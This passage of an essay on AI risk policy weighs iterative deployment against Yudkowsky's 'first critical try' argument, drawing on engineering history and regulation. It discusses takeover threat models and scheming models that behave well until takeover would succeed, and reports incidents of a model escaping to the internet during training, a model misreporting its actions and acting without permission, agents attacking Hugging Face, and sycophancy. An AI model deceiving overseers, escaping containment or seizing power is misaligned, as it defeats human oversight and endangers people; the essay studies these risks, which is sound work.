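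Wildavsky would have recognised this as a demand for trial without error. It would have been absurd for GPT-2, but it is much more reasonable for a system whose own developers take the risk of extinction seriously. OpenAI has since accepted some of the burden. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. That month Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and called for widely mandated safety standards. He thinks the best argument for moving quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI, but says this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

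Mowshowitz agrees with iterative deployment for current systems if developers take proper precautions. He expects later models to go through what he calls phase changes, where existing precautions stop working. The same growth in ability could let a model defeat its safeguards and make the resulting failure more dangerous, so a series of small failures might leave developers overconfident. He thinks iterative deployment can be great only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

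Mowshowitz also considers how releases affect the wider AI industry. ChatGPT's launch brought a rush of money and attention to AI, and rivals can copy or study a model once it is available. Releasing a system to learn from it may therefore leave developers less time to apply what they learn. He suspects that OpenAI releases models mainly because it is good business, and that the safety argument happens to support release for now. That would not make the argument wrong, but it gives some reason to fear that OpenAI would keep releasing models after the argument stopped supporting release.

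Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI was engaged in "reckless experimenting on the public". Limited release only partly answers this criticism. The employees who used the long-running model presumably knew it was experimental, but the people who run the website where it published its results had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

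### Other developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has relied less on the argument that developers learn from public use. Its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that some serious safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study. This is a reason to build them but not necessarily to release them. Anthropic used its first Claude model for safety research in 2022 before offering it to the public.

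Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 for releasing models that anyone can download, saying that many outsiders could then scrutinise them and make them safer. OpenAI supports some releases of this kind, but in comments to the United States government it described cutting off people who were using its models to help with cyberattacks. It could do so because the models ran on its own computers. If those people had been able to download the models, they could have kept using them.

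Mowshowitz also distinguishes between closed and open releases, and thinks a developer can responsibly take more risks with a closed one because it has better options if something goes wrong. Outsiders may well find more faults in an open model because they can examine its internals, but the developer can't recall the copies once they find one.

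## The objection that some failures allow no second try

The arguments above for tolerating failure assume that somebody survives to learn from it. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error can't work for existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, because people would have no chance to learn from the error. Wildavsky generally favored trial and error, but he also thought that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. It remains open whether AI failures could be bad enough to rule out a second try, and what would follow if they could.

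Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in his May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that humanity will get one real attempt at aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI), because a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone. ASI means AI far more capable than any human, and aligning it means giving it goals that lead it to do what people want. Yudkowsky illustrates his argument with three historical cases.

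### Two space probes and a line of forts

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. The designers had expected faults to appear after launch, so they had built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers on Earth sent an update to stop the battery running too low, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, including any that might have corrected the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

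Yudkowsky compares the radio updates to an aircraft's wings, which hold it up without removing its weight. Engineers could repair some of Viking's faults from Earth, but when a fault struck the means of repair, they couldn't reach the lander to fix it. The equivalent in AI would be a fault that stopped people from retraining a system or switching it off. The case is a good reason not to treat a repair mechanism as a guarantee, though it doesn't show that planning for repairs is useless, since the lander had already worked for six years.

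Mars Observer, another NASA probe, cost $813 million and left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. As Yudkowsky tells it, the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics about as well as anybody could. But Mars Observer differed from the earlier probes, and no test on Earth could have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

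De Havilland had drawn the wrong conclusion from its test of the Comet for a similar reason. The cabin section it tested differed from the cabins in service. Both organisations survived to try again. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says Mars Observer was a single try for the people who had staked part of their careers on it, but not for humanity.

His third case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. The French army had learned a great deal from the First World War, some of it wrong, and the line's designers applied those lessons. Yudkowsky thinks the forts would easily have won that war. The designers left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected German troops to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, by which time French troops would be in position. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly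 enough to defeat that plan, and France fell.

A commenter on the essay, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, objects that the Maginot Line did what its planners wanted. In this account, they meant it to push the Germans into a single decisive battle, preferably in Belgium, which the French field army then lost. If so, the forts are a poor example of a failed defence, but the objection doesn't affect Yudkowsky's main point, because France could not fight the campaign again whatever the reason it lost.

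A commenter named Steve made a more damaging objection, which is that Germany also had only one try at invading France, and it succeeded. When two sides each have a single try, one usually wins, so having a single try doesn't by itself make failure likely. Steve thinks the odds depend more on how much the tests differ from the real event and on how hard the task is. On those grounds he mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about AI.

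### Repairable errors and gradual change

Many people answer Yudkowsky by pointing out that AI developers make mistakes all the time and correct them. He replies that this confuses a project with its parts. The founder of a shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, but the company is finished if the money or the staff's patience runs out. Likewise, France could lose soldiers and even battles without losing the war, but it had only one try at the war as a whole.

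A record of successful repairs is weak evidence that later failures will also be repairable. Suppose a project will make 1,000 errors, and only the last is irreparable. The people running it will have repaired every error until the one that ends the project. Petroski's bridges posed much the same problem, since years of safe traffic could not reveal how much margin was left. The problem is worse for existential risks, because nobody can look back on a case where humanity failed to recover.

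Another common answer is that AI will advance gradually, so people will see trouble coming. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on this premise. Yudkowsky replies that gradual processes can still end in disaster. Mars Observer travelled to Mars gradually, and the German battalions crossed the French border one after another, but France had only days to rebuild defences that would have taken years.

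Another comment on the essay puts this in terms of control theory, the engineering of keeping a system on course. People lose control of a process when it goes wrong faster than they can notice and correct it. NASA lost its only means of correcting Viking 1, and it had no sensor on Mars Observer to show that the vapours were building up. French planners underestimated the Germans' speed and overestimated their own army's. Gradual change therefore helps people who can detect the problem and act before it becomes too large.

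Gradual change also doesn't remove the sharp difference between a failure that people survive and one they don't. In a series of AI systems, each slightly more capable than the last, the first might have no chance of seizing power if it tried, and later ones a 1 per cent chance, then 5, then 20, then 60. The chance rises gradually, but after any single attempt people either regain control or lose it for good. They might also not know which of these chances applied to the system they were using.

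Steve offers a useful test for arguments from gradual progress, which is whether they explain how success at each step makes the next one safer. Suppose someone fears that a nuclear bomb of a certain size would set fire to the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb a tenth as large, and then one a fifth as large, would give no reason to fear it less, because the small explosions would be harmless whether or not the large one was.

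Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Hans Bethe used calculations to address the fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Small experiments could check the physics behind such a calculation. So safe experiments can help predict the result of a dangerous one if a theory connects them. AI developers have much less theory of this kind, as Pachocki admits of OpenAI.

### Why the form of the argument proves little

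Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that people take critical tries constantly. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is betting that it isn't poisoned, and if it is, they could die without a chance to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because bottled water is almost never poisonous.

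The same is true of risks to all of humanity. Carlsmith imagines a small experiment near a supervolcano, which in principle could set off an eruption that kills all humans. By definition, nobody can learn from an existential failure, so no existential risk allows a second try, including the absurdly unlikely ones. An argument that an action is dangerous must therefore also show that it has a reasonable chance of failing.

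A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay named Matthew raised a similar objection, asking whether every extinction threat allows only one try. If "only one try" just means that extinction is irreversible, it adds nothing to calling something an extinction threat. The best reply he received distinguishes a critical try from a deadline. If astronomers see an asteroid early enough, people can send a mission to deflect it and, if that fails, send another. Time limits the number of tries, but one failure need not prevent another try. Releasing a hostile superintelligence is different because the attempt itself could kill the people who would have made the next one.

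Carlsmith also observes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as NASA did with the moon landing. They usually do it by working in safer settings that resemble the dangerous one until they know enough to be confident. He thinks the core of the worry about AI is that this method won't work. That claim needs its own evidence, because even if nobody could recover from a particular failure, people might have learned enough from lesser ones to avoid it, for example by catching an AI that tried and failed to seize power.

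A release can also be safe even if the developer hasn't solved the problem. Suppose a developer can't tell whether a system is scheming, meaning that it only pretends to be aligned in order to gain power later. The release would be safe anyway if the developer's training method never produces schemers, which might turn out to be the case. Carlsmith does not recommend relying on this. Someone who released a system while putting the chance of disaster at 10 per cent would be taking an appalling risk, even if it later emerged that there had been no danger.

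### Four ways to lose control

A first critical try in AI requires that some AI has become able to cause an irreversible failure. Carlsmith calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the power to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Before that point people are protected partly by the AI's weakness. Afterwards they depend on its not wanting to take over. He distinguishes four kinds:

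- Unilateral advantage: one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
- Coordination advantage: a group of AI agents could take over by working together, and they would be able to work together if they tried.
- Short-term correlation advantage: humanity would lose control if enough AI agents sought power within a fairly short period, even without cooperating.
- Long-term correlation advantage: the same would happen if they did so over a longer period.

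Carlsmith thinks that people could avoid ever giving one AI agent a unilateral advantage, and that they should try. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single agent could defeat it. This means spreading power widely, including power that comes from AI, and continually improving defences. Maintaining that balance would be hard if one system could copy or improve itself very quickly, or started far ahead of the others.

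A coordination advantage is harder to avoid, because the obvious defence against one superintelligent agent is another. A company may need a superintelligent defender to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and a country may need an AI-run army to face another. If the defending agents joined the attackers, they could overpower humanity together. Carlsmith suggests relying partly on tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and on technology whose safety humans can verify. People could also deny agents private channels for making plans, though he doubts this would work against highly superintelligent agents that operate in ways humans can't follow.

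Yudkowsky also thinks that plans in which several superintelligences restrain one another would fail, because the superintelligences could do better by bargaining among themselves and ignoring human interests. Even if he is wrong, such an arrangement would have to work the first time. A plan for surviving a critical try may greatly lower the risk of failure without changing the consequences of failure.

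Carlsmith considers a short-term correlation advantage even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage, because blocking communication between agents doesn't prevent it. A war or natural disaster could give many agents a reason to seize power at once. One agent's visible rebellion could also encourage others to join without any prior plan. If the incidents are spread over a longer period, people have more time to contain each one, so an agent that escapes in January may be back under its developers' control by July. A long-term correlation advantage is therefore easier to prevent than a short-term one, but it would be more dangerous because the failures would not need to happen close together.

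The four kinds may not cover every way of losing control. One comment on Carlsmith's essay argues that humans could lose meaningful control before any AI was able to take it, because competition would favour whoever left more decisions to machines. In that case, there may be no single release that looks like the critical one. Another comment dismisses attempts to predict the behaviour of future agents by pure reasoning, and says that nobody worries about phone assistants plotting to give everyone wrong directions. That was a reasonable warning against overconfidence in 2024, but the example is much less convincing since the attack on Hugging Face.

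### How much people can learn beforehand

The longest argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay is about whether his critics had understood him. Oliver Habryka collected earlier remarks by several of them, including Carlsmith and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano had complained that Yudkowsky conflates two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing useful about it beforehand.

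Yudkowsky does not hold the second claim in that form. In a statement that Carlsmith quotes, he had already granted that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. He also denies ever having said that people should align a superintelligence by pure theory. One of his defenders argued that learning something may not be enough, just as a painter who sells some paintings may still be unable to pay the rent. This correction is fair, but it makes the dispute one about how much people can learn beforehand and how much they need to learn. A commenter named Ryan objected that nothing in Yudkowsky's essay establishes either amount.

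Sam Marks, another of the critics on Habryka's list, gave what is probably the strongest reply. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, since each new level of AI ability brings some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. But he thinks researchers can lower that chance substantially by studying weaker systems and using them to strengthen the world's defences and work on alignment. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks complains that Yudkowsky describes many ways such preparation could fail but rarely considers the best reasons to think it would succeed.

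Ryan describes one of those reasons. If a dangerous tendency appears early, researchers can study it in systems too weak to do much harm, and if it appears late, they will have had fairly trustworthy systems to help them prepare. The argument is weakest if stronger systems go through the phase changes that Mowshowitz expects.

Yudkowsky has a good reason to expect this. Lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he would steal a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten. An AI that reasons well will likewise see that it can't yet defeat humanity, and may behave well until it can. Every safe experiment differs from the dangerous situation in what matters most to such an AI, which is whether a takeover would succeed.

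This argument is stronger than his analogy with space probes. Whether the valve on Mars Observer leaked did not depend on who was watching. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project calls this a huge difference between alignment and almost every other kind of engineering, since rockets and cars don't try to work out whether they are in a test. The 2026 safety report mentioned earlier found that some current AI models can already do this. Tests can still reveal misbehaviour if a system hides it badly or acts without planning, and researchers who could examine a model's internal workings might detect a plan before the model carried it out.

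Kokotajlo also explains why "first" and "critical" are matters of degree. Launching a capsule to the space station after ten successful flights of identical capsules is barely a first try, even with new astronauts, but sending a rocket into orbit when no earlier one has reached space clearly is. For AI, he expects large differences between the tests and the critical moment. By then, the model may have had new training, may know it is no longer being tested, and may have developed new ideas while working with many copies of itself.

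Small satellites give a rough idea of how much repetition can help. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer, reports that about half of the early cubesats, very small satellites built from standard parts, never made contact after launch or failed within days. The figure later fell to about 20 per cent. He thinks this was mostly because some companies launched many copies of the same satellite and universities could buy components that had already flown. A university's first satellite could then partly repeat earlier ones. But a component on its tenth flight meets roughly the same conditions as on its ninth. AI developers would get the same benefit only if each new system, and the conditions it was used in, were as similar to the last.

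### More than one critical try

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because AI systems will help to build their successors and each generation could go wrong. He guesses that with a single critical try, and no problem beyond the usual optimism of people who run projects, humanity would have about a two-thirds chance of success. If there were two such tries and they were independent, the chance of succeeding at both would be (2/3)² = 4/9, or about 44 per cent. After also accounting for poor understanding, secrecy and racing between companies, he estimates an 80 or 90 per cent chance of failure if companies race ahead with their current plans. These are his guesses, and he says he has no good way of calculating them.

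The risk of each try would have to fall quickly for humanity to survive a long series. Suppose the first try carries a one-half chance of catastrophe, the second a third, the third a quarter, and so on. The chance of surviving ten tries is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11,

or about 9 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero as the tries continue. If the risks were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving ten would be about 55 per cent, and it would never fall below 50 per cent. In both series each try is safer than the one before, but only in the second do people learn fast enough to have a lasting chance.

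Marks expects the series to end either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AI systems that can manage later dangers properly. Yudkowsky also thinks that a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned superintelligence could easily align the next one. They disagree about how likely people are to get that far.

Many researchers hope to reach that point by having AI do much of the alignment research. Wagner was surprised that Yudkowsky wrote so little about this in his essay, since it is perhaps the main reason thoughtful optimists give. He suggested some objections himself. It may be easier for AI to improve AI's abilities than its safety, so developers would need restraint. A system may have to be well aligned before anyone can trust its alignment research. Useful results may also come only after the systems are able to take over.

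Time matters here as well as method. *The Problem* mainly recommends not building superintelligence at all. In a discussion of the essay, one commenter asks whether three years of working with AI systems of nearly human ability would change that conclusion, but concedes that the work might still be too fast and sloppy to save anyone. Three years would be ample time to fix a known fault, but nobody can say whether it would be enough to develop a science of alignment, which doesn't yet exist.

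### The argument about Starship

After SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up on its first full test flight in April 2023, Yudkowsky remarked that a company able to align a superintelligence on the first try would have landed the rocket on the first try. He was arguing that rockets are the easier problem, and that even very good engineers don't solve it without failures.

Critics pointed out that SpaceX had not been trying to avoid every failure. The rocket carried no crew, and blowing one up was probably cheaper than spending years making sure it would land. The explosion therefore showed which risks SpaceX was willing to take, but gave little evidence of what it could have done if it had needed to succeed the first time.

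One critic argued that the useful question is how much harder it would be to succeed on the first try. If having to succeed the first time added 10 per cent to the cost of a rocket, people could manage it. If it doubled the cost, the problem would be serious but not hopeless, and if it multiplied the cost by ten, they would face a difficult political choice. The critic also argued that people who have no second chance may still be able to experiment beforehand. A company that could launch its largest rocket only once could still fire engines on a stand and fly smaller rockets.

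This critic granted Yudkowsky a more modest conclusion, that the fastest and cheapest way to build powerful AI would probably end badly. To avoid that, developers would have to give up some of their lead or work under rules that stopped rivals from taking the cheaper route. Even this is a considerable concession, since the companies are racing one another. But the argument from cost wrongly assumes that developers can get the missing knowledge by spending more. A rocket company can pay for a test that closely resembles a launch, but nobody yet knows how to test for some of the differences between a weak AI and a superintelligence.

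Starship's failure also carried some irreversible risk. The launch scattered debris further than expected, and American regulators grounded the rocket while they investigated. They later let it fly again, but they could have ended the programme. An organisation may underestimate the consequences of its own failure because it has not considered how other people will respond.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

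Yudkowsky concludes that nobody wise would try to build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. To support this, he needs to show that some AI system or group of systems will become able to disempower humanity, and that a failure at that point would be permanent. He also needs to show that developers won't learn enough beforehand to prevent such a failure, and that systems built without that knowledge are likely to fail.

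His critics in these exchanges mostly accept that a takeover would be permanent. One commenter objects that a badly aligned AI might not try to take over, but might instead cheat on its tasks or behave erratically in new situations, which people could usually correct. If Carlsmith is right that people can keep the rest of the world strong enough, they can also prevent any single AI from being able to take over. But he has doubts about stopping groups of agents, so it is risky to plan on never facing a critical try.

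Because the failure would be permanent, releasing such a system and learning from whatever happens is not an acceptable policy. But permanence doesn't show that failure is likely. Yudkowsky's estimate of the likelihood depends on his beliefs that people will learn little from weaker systems and that alignment is hard, and Marks and Ryan dispute both. Examples such as space probes and forts can't settle the matter, because an optimist can cite the moon landing in reply.

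Yudkowsky's best argument on the disputed premises is his comparison with other engineers. If someone asked an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, the engineer would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. NASA's careful procedures can only make a sound design work reliably. Yudkowsky thinks people understand how today's language models work internally even less well than they understand ageing. Someone who rejects his conclusion can claim that this knowledge will improve soon enough, or that alignment will be easy enough not to need it.

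Kokotajlo's distinction suggests what developers could do about a critical try without first settling how likely it is to fail. They can make it less of a first try by testing under conditions very close to the real ones, if they can stop the AI from recognising the test. They can also make it less critical by adding monitoring and independent safeguards, so that people can still respond after a failure. A developer who does neither is relying on the system already being safe.

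## The proposal to keep early failures small

Developers who expect to learn from failures can often choose how large those failures will be, where they will happen and whom they will hurt. The Wright brothers did this when they invented the aeroplane. Otto Lilienthal had made many successful glider flights before them, but on one flight he lost control, fell and broke his neck. The Wrights decided that control was the main problem and worked on it for years with gliders before they fitted a motor. Wilbur Wright reasoned that once a pilot could control the machine in all conditions, a motor failure would mean only a slow descent and a safe landing.

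The Wright brothers sometimes stood on the ground and flew a glider like a kite, so a crash would damage little more than the glider. When they went up themselves, they flew low over the soft sand at Kitty Hawk. They found they couldn't trust the published tables of aerodynamic data, so they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements. Samuel Langley had started earlier and had more money, but he prioritized power over control, and his last aircraft crashed into the water.

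Even so, Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration in 1908, badly injuring himself and killing his passenger, army lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The brothers' precautions had reduced the harm from the failures they learned from, but had not made flight safe. People can limit the size of a failure only if they have some idea of what it will be, and here the Wrights had an advantage over the early X-ray workers, because anyone could see that a fall might kill a pilot.

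### Improving on trial and error

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988, first published in 1986), the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse ask why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They focused on threats that might kill thousands of people a year. They had expected to find that the government had managed these risks badly, but instead found "a surprisingly intelligent process".

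Morone and Woodhouse, whom Wildavsky encouraged and advised, agree with him that people handle complex problems partly by making errors and correcting them, but they argue that this suits some technologies badly. A trial may expose the whole globe at once. The damage may be irreversible, as when waste contaminates an underground water supply that takes centuries to replenish. Evidence may come late; with DDT it took about 25 years. There may be too many possible errors to watch, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals American companies were using.

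Pesticides were their test case for plain trial and error, because for a century farmers could use them with few restrictions. Some lessons came quickly. In the 1870s beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying, and entomologists checked whether spraying was the cause by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual. Most of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blooming, and orchardists soon complied because they needed bees to pollinate their crops.

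People took much longer to notice the damage to the soil. A few early tests showed signs of harm, but more reassuring results got more publicity, and farmers could see that their harvests were improving. By the 1920s some orchard soils held more than forty times the natural amount of arsenic, and newly planted trees were dying. Morone and Woodhouse still conclude that trial and error worked better than they had thought possible, and that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two earlier. The long delays slowed learning but did not prevent it. They attribute some of this success to luck, because nature had proved more resilient than anyone could reasonably have expected.

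Their improved version keeps learning from experience and adds four other strategies:

- Protection: prevent the accidents that people can foresee, and limit the damage from those they can't.
- Caution: while the size and likelihood of a harm are unknown, plan for the worst case and not the most likely one.
- Testing: look for errors actively instead of waiting for them to appear in use.
- Priorities: decide which risks to study first, since nobody can study them all.

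Wildavsky objected to caution as a strategy, arguing that it counts the badness of an outcome twice. Morone and Woodhouse thought regulators had often shown too little caution.

Nuclear power relies heavily on protection. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that operators can't learn to prevent the worst accidents by having them, because severe accidents are so rare that most people in the industry will never experience one. Engineers therefore put several layers of safeguards into the equipment, operating procedures and training, so that one fault need not lead to disaster. Operators learn from the smaller failures that those layers stop. It is also fairly easy to monitor the plants and pass lessons on, because there are only a few of them and technically competent organisations run them.

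The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed poor management, maintenance errors, operator errors and design faults. It was a financial disaster for the plant's owner. But Morone and Woodhouse report that the average radiation dose to people living within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of their annual dose from natural sources. The accident gave engineers a long list of faults to correct, with almost no harm to public health. At Chernobyl in 1986, reckless operators with too little training ran a reactor of dangerous design. About 35 people died soon afterwards, and scientists project about 4,000 early deaths from cancer among the five million people who received lower doses.

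Precautions can kill people too. The evacuation after the 2011 Fukushima accident led to about fifty deaths among ill and elderly people, while the projected number of radiation deaths rounds to zero, partly because people had left. The UCLA article goes further, arguing that replacing every American coal plant with a Soviet reactor like Chernobyl's would save thousands of lives, even with three such disasters a year. But by its own figures, coal pollution killed 13,200 Americans in 2010 and three Chernobyls would kill about 12,100, so the saving would be nearer 1,100. The comparison also counts only deaths, but it does support Wildavsky's warning that refusing one risk means accepting another.

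Morone and Woodhouse found the most complete use of their strategies in research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s people feared that this would create new epidemics. Scientists worked under special rules and safeguards, and thousands of experiments produced no known health problem. By the end of the decade most of the fear had gone. That record can't show whether the precautions worked or the experiments had never been very dangerous. But if the fears had been right, the first failures would have happened in laboratories prepared for them.

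Morone and Woodhouse admit that the American record may be partly due to luck, and that some cancers from recent chemicals might still appear. The record also looks better because they counted only the United States, which excludes the 1984 chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed several thousand people. Lowrance, reviewing the book in *And Grappling With Its Risks*, noted that Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger happened the same year it was published.

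### Acting before the facts are in

These strategies work best when adopted early, which is also when the case for them is hardest to make. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this dilemma. When a technology is new, people don't know enough about its harms to choose the right controls. By the time they do, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

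Industrial countries have repeatedly escaped the dilemma, so it isn't absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators do better when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm, as when a new type of factory emits a well-known pollutant. They also do better when precautions are built into equipment and daily routines, or when the risk comes from research rather than a widely used product. They do worse when the harm works in a new way or depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology has broad and poorly defined abilities.

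Advanced AI has all three features that make control hard. But some of its worst failures so far, including the attack on Hugging Face, have come from research and testing at a few companies. That helps, because those companies can change how they run an evaluation far more easily than a government can change how millions of people use a product.

The legal scholar Matthew Wansley argues in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) that American administrative law makes the dilemma worse. To issue a rule, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, respond to comments, show that the benefits justify the costs, and then defend the rule in court. With a new technology, the agency often lacks the facts to do this, so it waits. Companies can lengthen the wait by flooding the agency with comments. Meanwhile the industry grows, and it may be strong enough to block the rule by the time the agency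 has the facts.

Wansley would let agencies organise experiments with a new technology while a moratorium banned or limited its use everywhere else. For example, before shops could sell electronic cigarettes to everyone, an agency might give them to randomly chosen smokers and see how many quit. When the experiment ended, the agency would have to begin making a rule or lift the moratorium. The moratorium would protect the public and stop the industry from becoming too powerful to regulate before the results came in.

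He prefers this to banning a technology until someone proves it safe, a rule that gives no clear answer when the technology creates one risk and reduces an older one. He also prefers it to leaving the matter to individual states, which may weaken their rules to compete for business.

Some harms develop too slowly for Wansley's method. Cancer appeared within a decade in some early X-ray workers but took far longer in many others, and a twenty-year moratorium would not be temporary. He also accepts that randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical when the risk is catastrophic. His proposal therefore suits failures that are serious but survivable and offers little help with the critical tries that worry Yudkowsky.

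Safety rules can be wrong at first too. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes that AI companies develop their safety practices much as they develop their products, by adopting rough versions early and improving them. He fears that waiting for research on AI risk to mature could take decades. He suggests that critics judge a company less by whether its commitments are rigorous than by how often it revises them and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. But a company can also weaken a commitment by revising it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it allowed itself to match a rival's dangerous release.

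### Who bears the early failures

Lilienthal and the Wrights risked their own lives, but most developers also put other people at risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across society.

The people who suffer an early failure may get protection only if they have some power over those who caused it. In late 1925 a British family fell ill with arsenic poisoning from American apples. Newspapers printed nearly a thousand cartoons, articles and editorials about the case, and the British government threatened to ban all American produce. American shippers then limited the arsenic on fruit for export. Morone and Woodhouse write that Americans kept eating fruit with more arsenic than Britain allowed, because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress.

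Workers have often been the first to find out that a chemical is dangerous. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. The agency withdrew its approval after workers at the Texas factory that made leptophos developed severe nervous disorders and the news media reported it. For the regulator, this was a small failure that led to a quick correction. But the workers had not agreed to be test subjects, and the agency already had reason to expect the harm.

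In 1994 the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer described society itself as a laboratory, because people can discover some effects of a technology only by releasing it. But researchers who experiment on people in an ordinary laboratory have duties to them. In 2016 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed conditions that an experiment with a new technology should meet. Among other things, the experimenters should:

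- have no other reasonable way to learn what they want to know;
- contain the risks, expand the trial gradually, monitor it and be willing to stop;
- get approval from a democratically legitimate body;
- inform the people exposed and let them influence the experiment or withdraw from it;
- give vulnerable people extra protection;
- make sure that any harm is reversible, or else compensate for it.

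OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, in April 2025, met some of these conditions. The company tried the model on a small group first, monitored the full release, and restored the old version within days. The update failed the first condition because OpenAI had not required a test for sycophancy, which would have been a reasonable way to find the fault. No public body approved the release. Users could leave, but flattery is hard for its recipient to recognise, so many of those at risk saw no reason to. The people most at risk were probably those asking for deeply personal advice, and OpenAI had only begun to notice how many of them there were. Restoring the old version could not undo any decisions that users had already made on bad advice.

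These conditions seem more useful as a scale, on which a developer owes people more as the possible harm grows, because demanding all of them for every software update would be absurd. A company that can't ask everyone affected can still start with people who have agreed to take part, and van de Poel's conditions give it a reason to do so that doesn't depend on how much it will learn.

### Restricted access and safety cases

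In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a Critical ability as one that could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, while a High ability could make existing ways worse. The testers can look for faults and use the model to find weaknesses in computer systems, while few people can misuse it. Limiting access works only as long as nobody steals the model or uses prompts to get around its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a later product, GPT-6 Cyber, introduced on 5 November.

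A developer also has to decide when a system is ready for more people to use. Engineers in some dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why a system is safe enough before they develop or deploy it.

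A safety case covers only a stated use. A developer can argue that a model is safe enough for fifty employees on an isolated network without claiming that it is safe for the public, so larger trials require more evidence. Requiring a safety case therefore differs from the rule that Wildavsky called trial without error, although both require the developer to argue for safety first.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documents on reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the measures the company wants them to cover: removing training tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether models recognise tests, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and having a monitor that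 can pause a run and alert someone. The guidelines did not cover deployment. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had added further safeguards. It had introduced safety cases, and a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before going to customers. Models in training have no live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out to find gaps. ITHome adds that a new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

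OpenAI needed such a system. On 20 September a model in training had used a flaw in the network settings to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The following week it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Internal tests found these faults before the model reached customers. But OpenAI writes its own safety cases, its own staff review them, and a board committee oversees the process, so the company decides how strict the method is.

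### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Safety cases don't limit how quickly a company moves from one system to the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also thinks that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at these figures.

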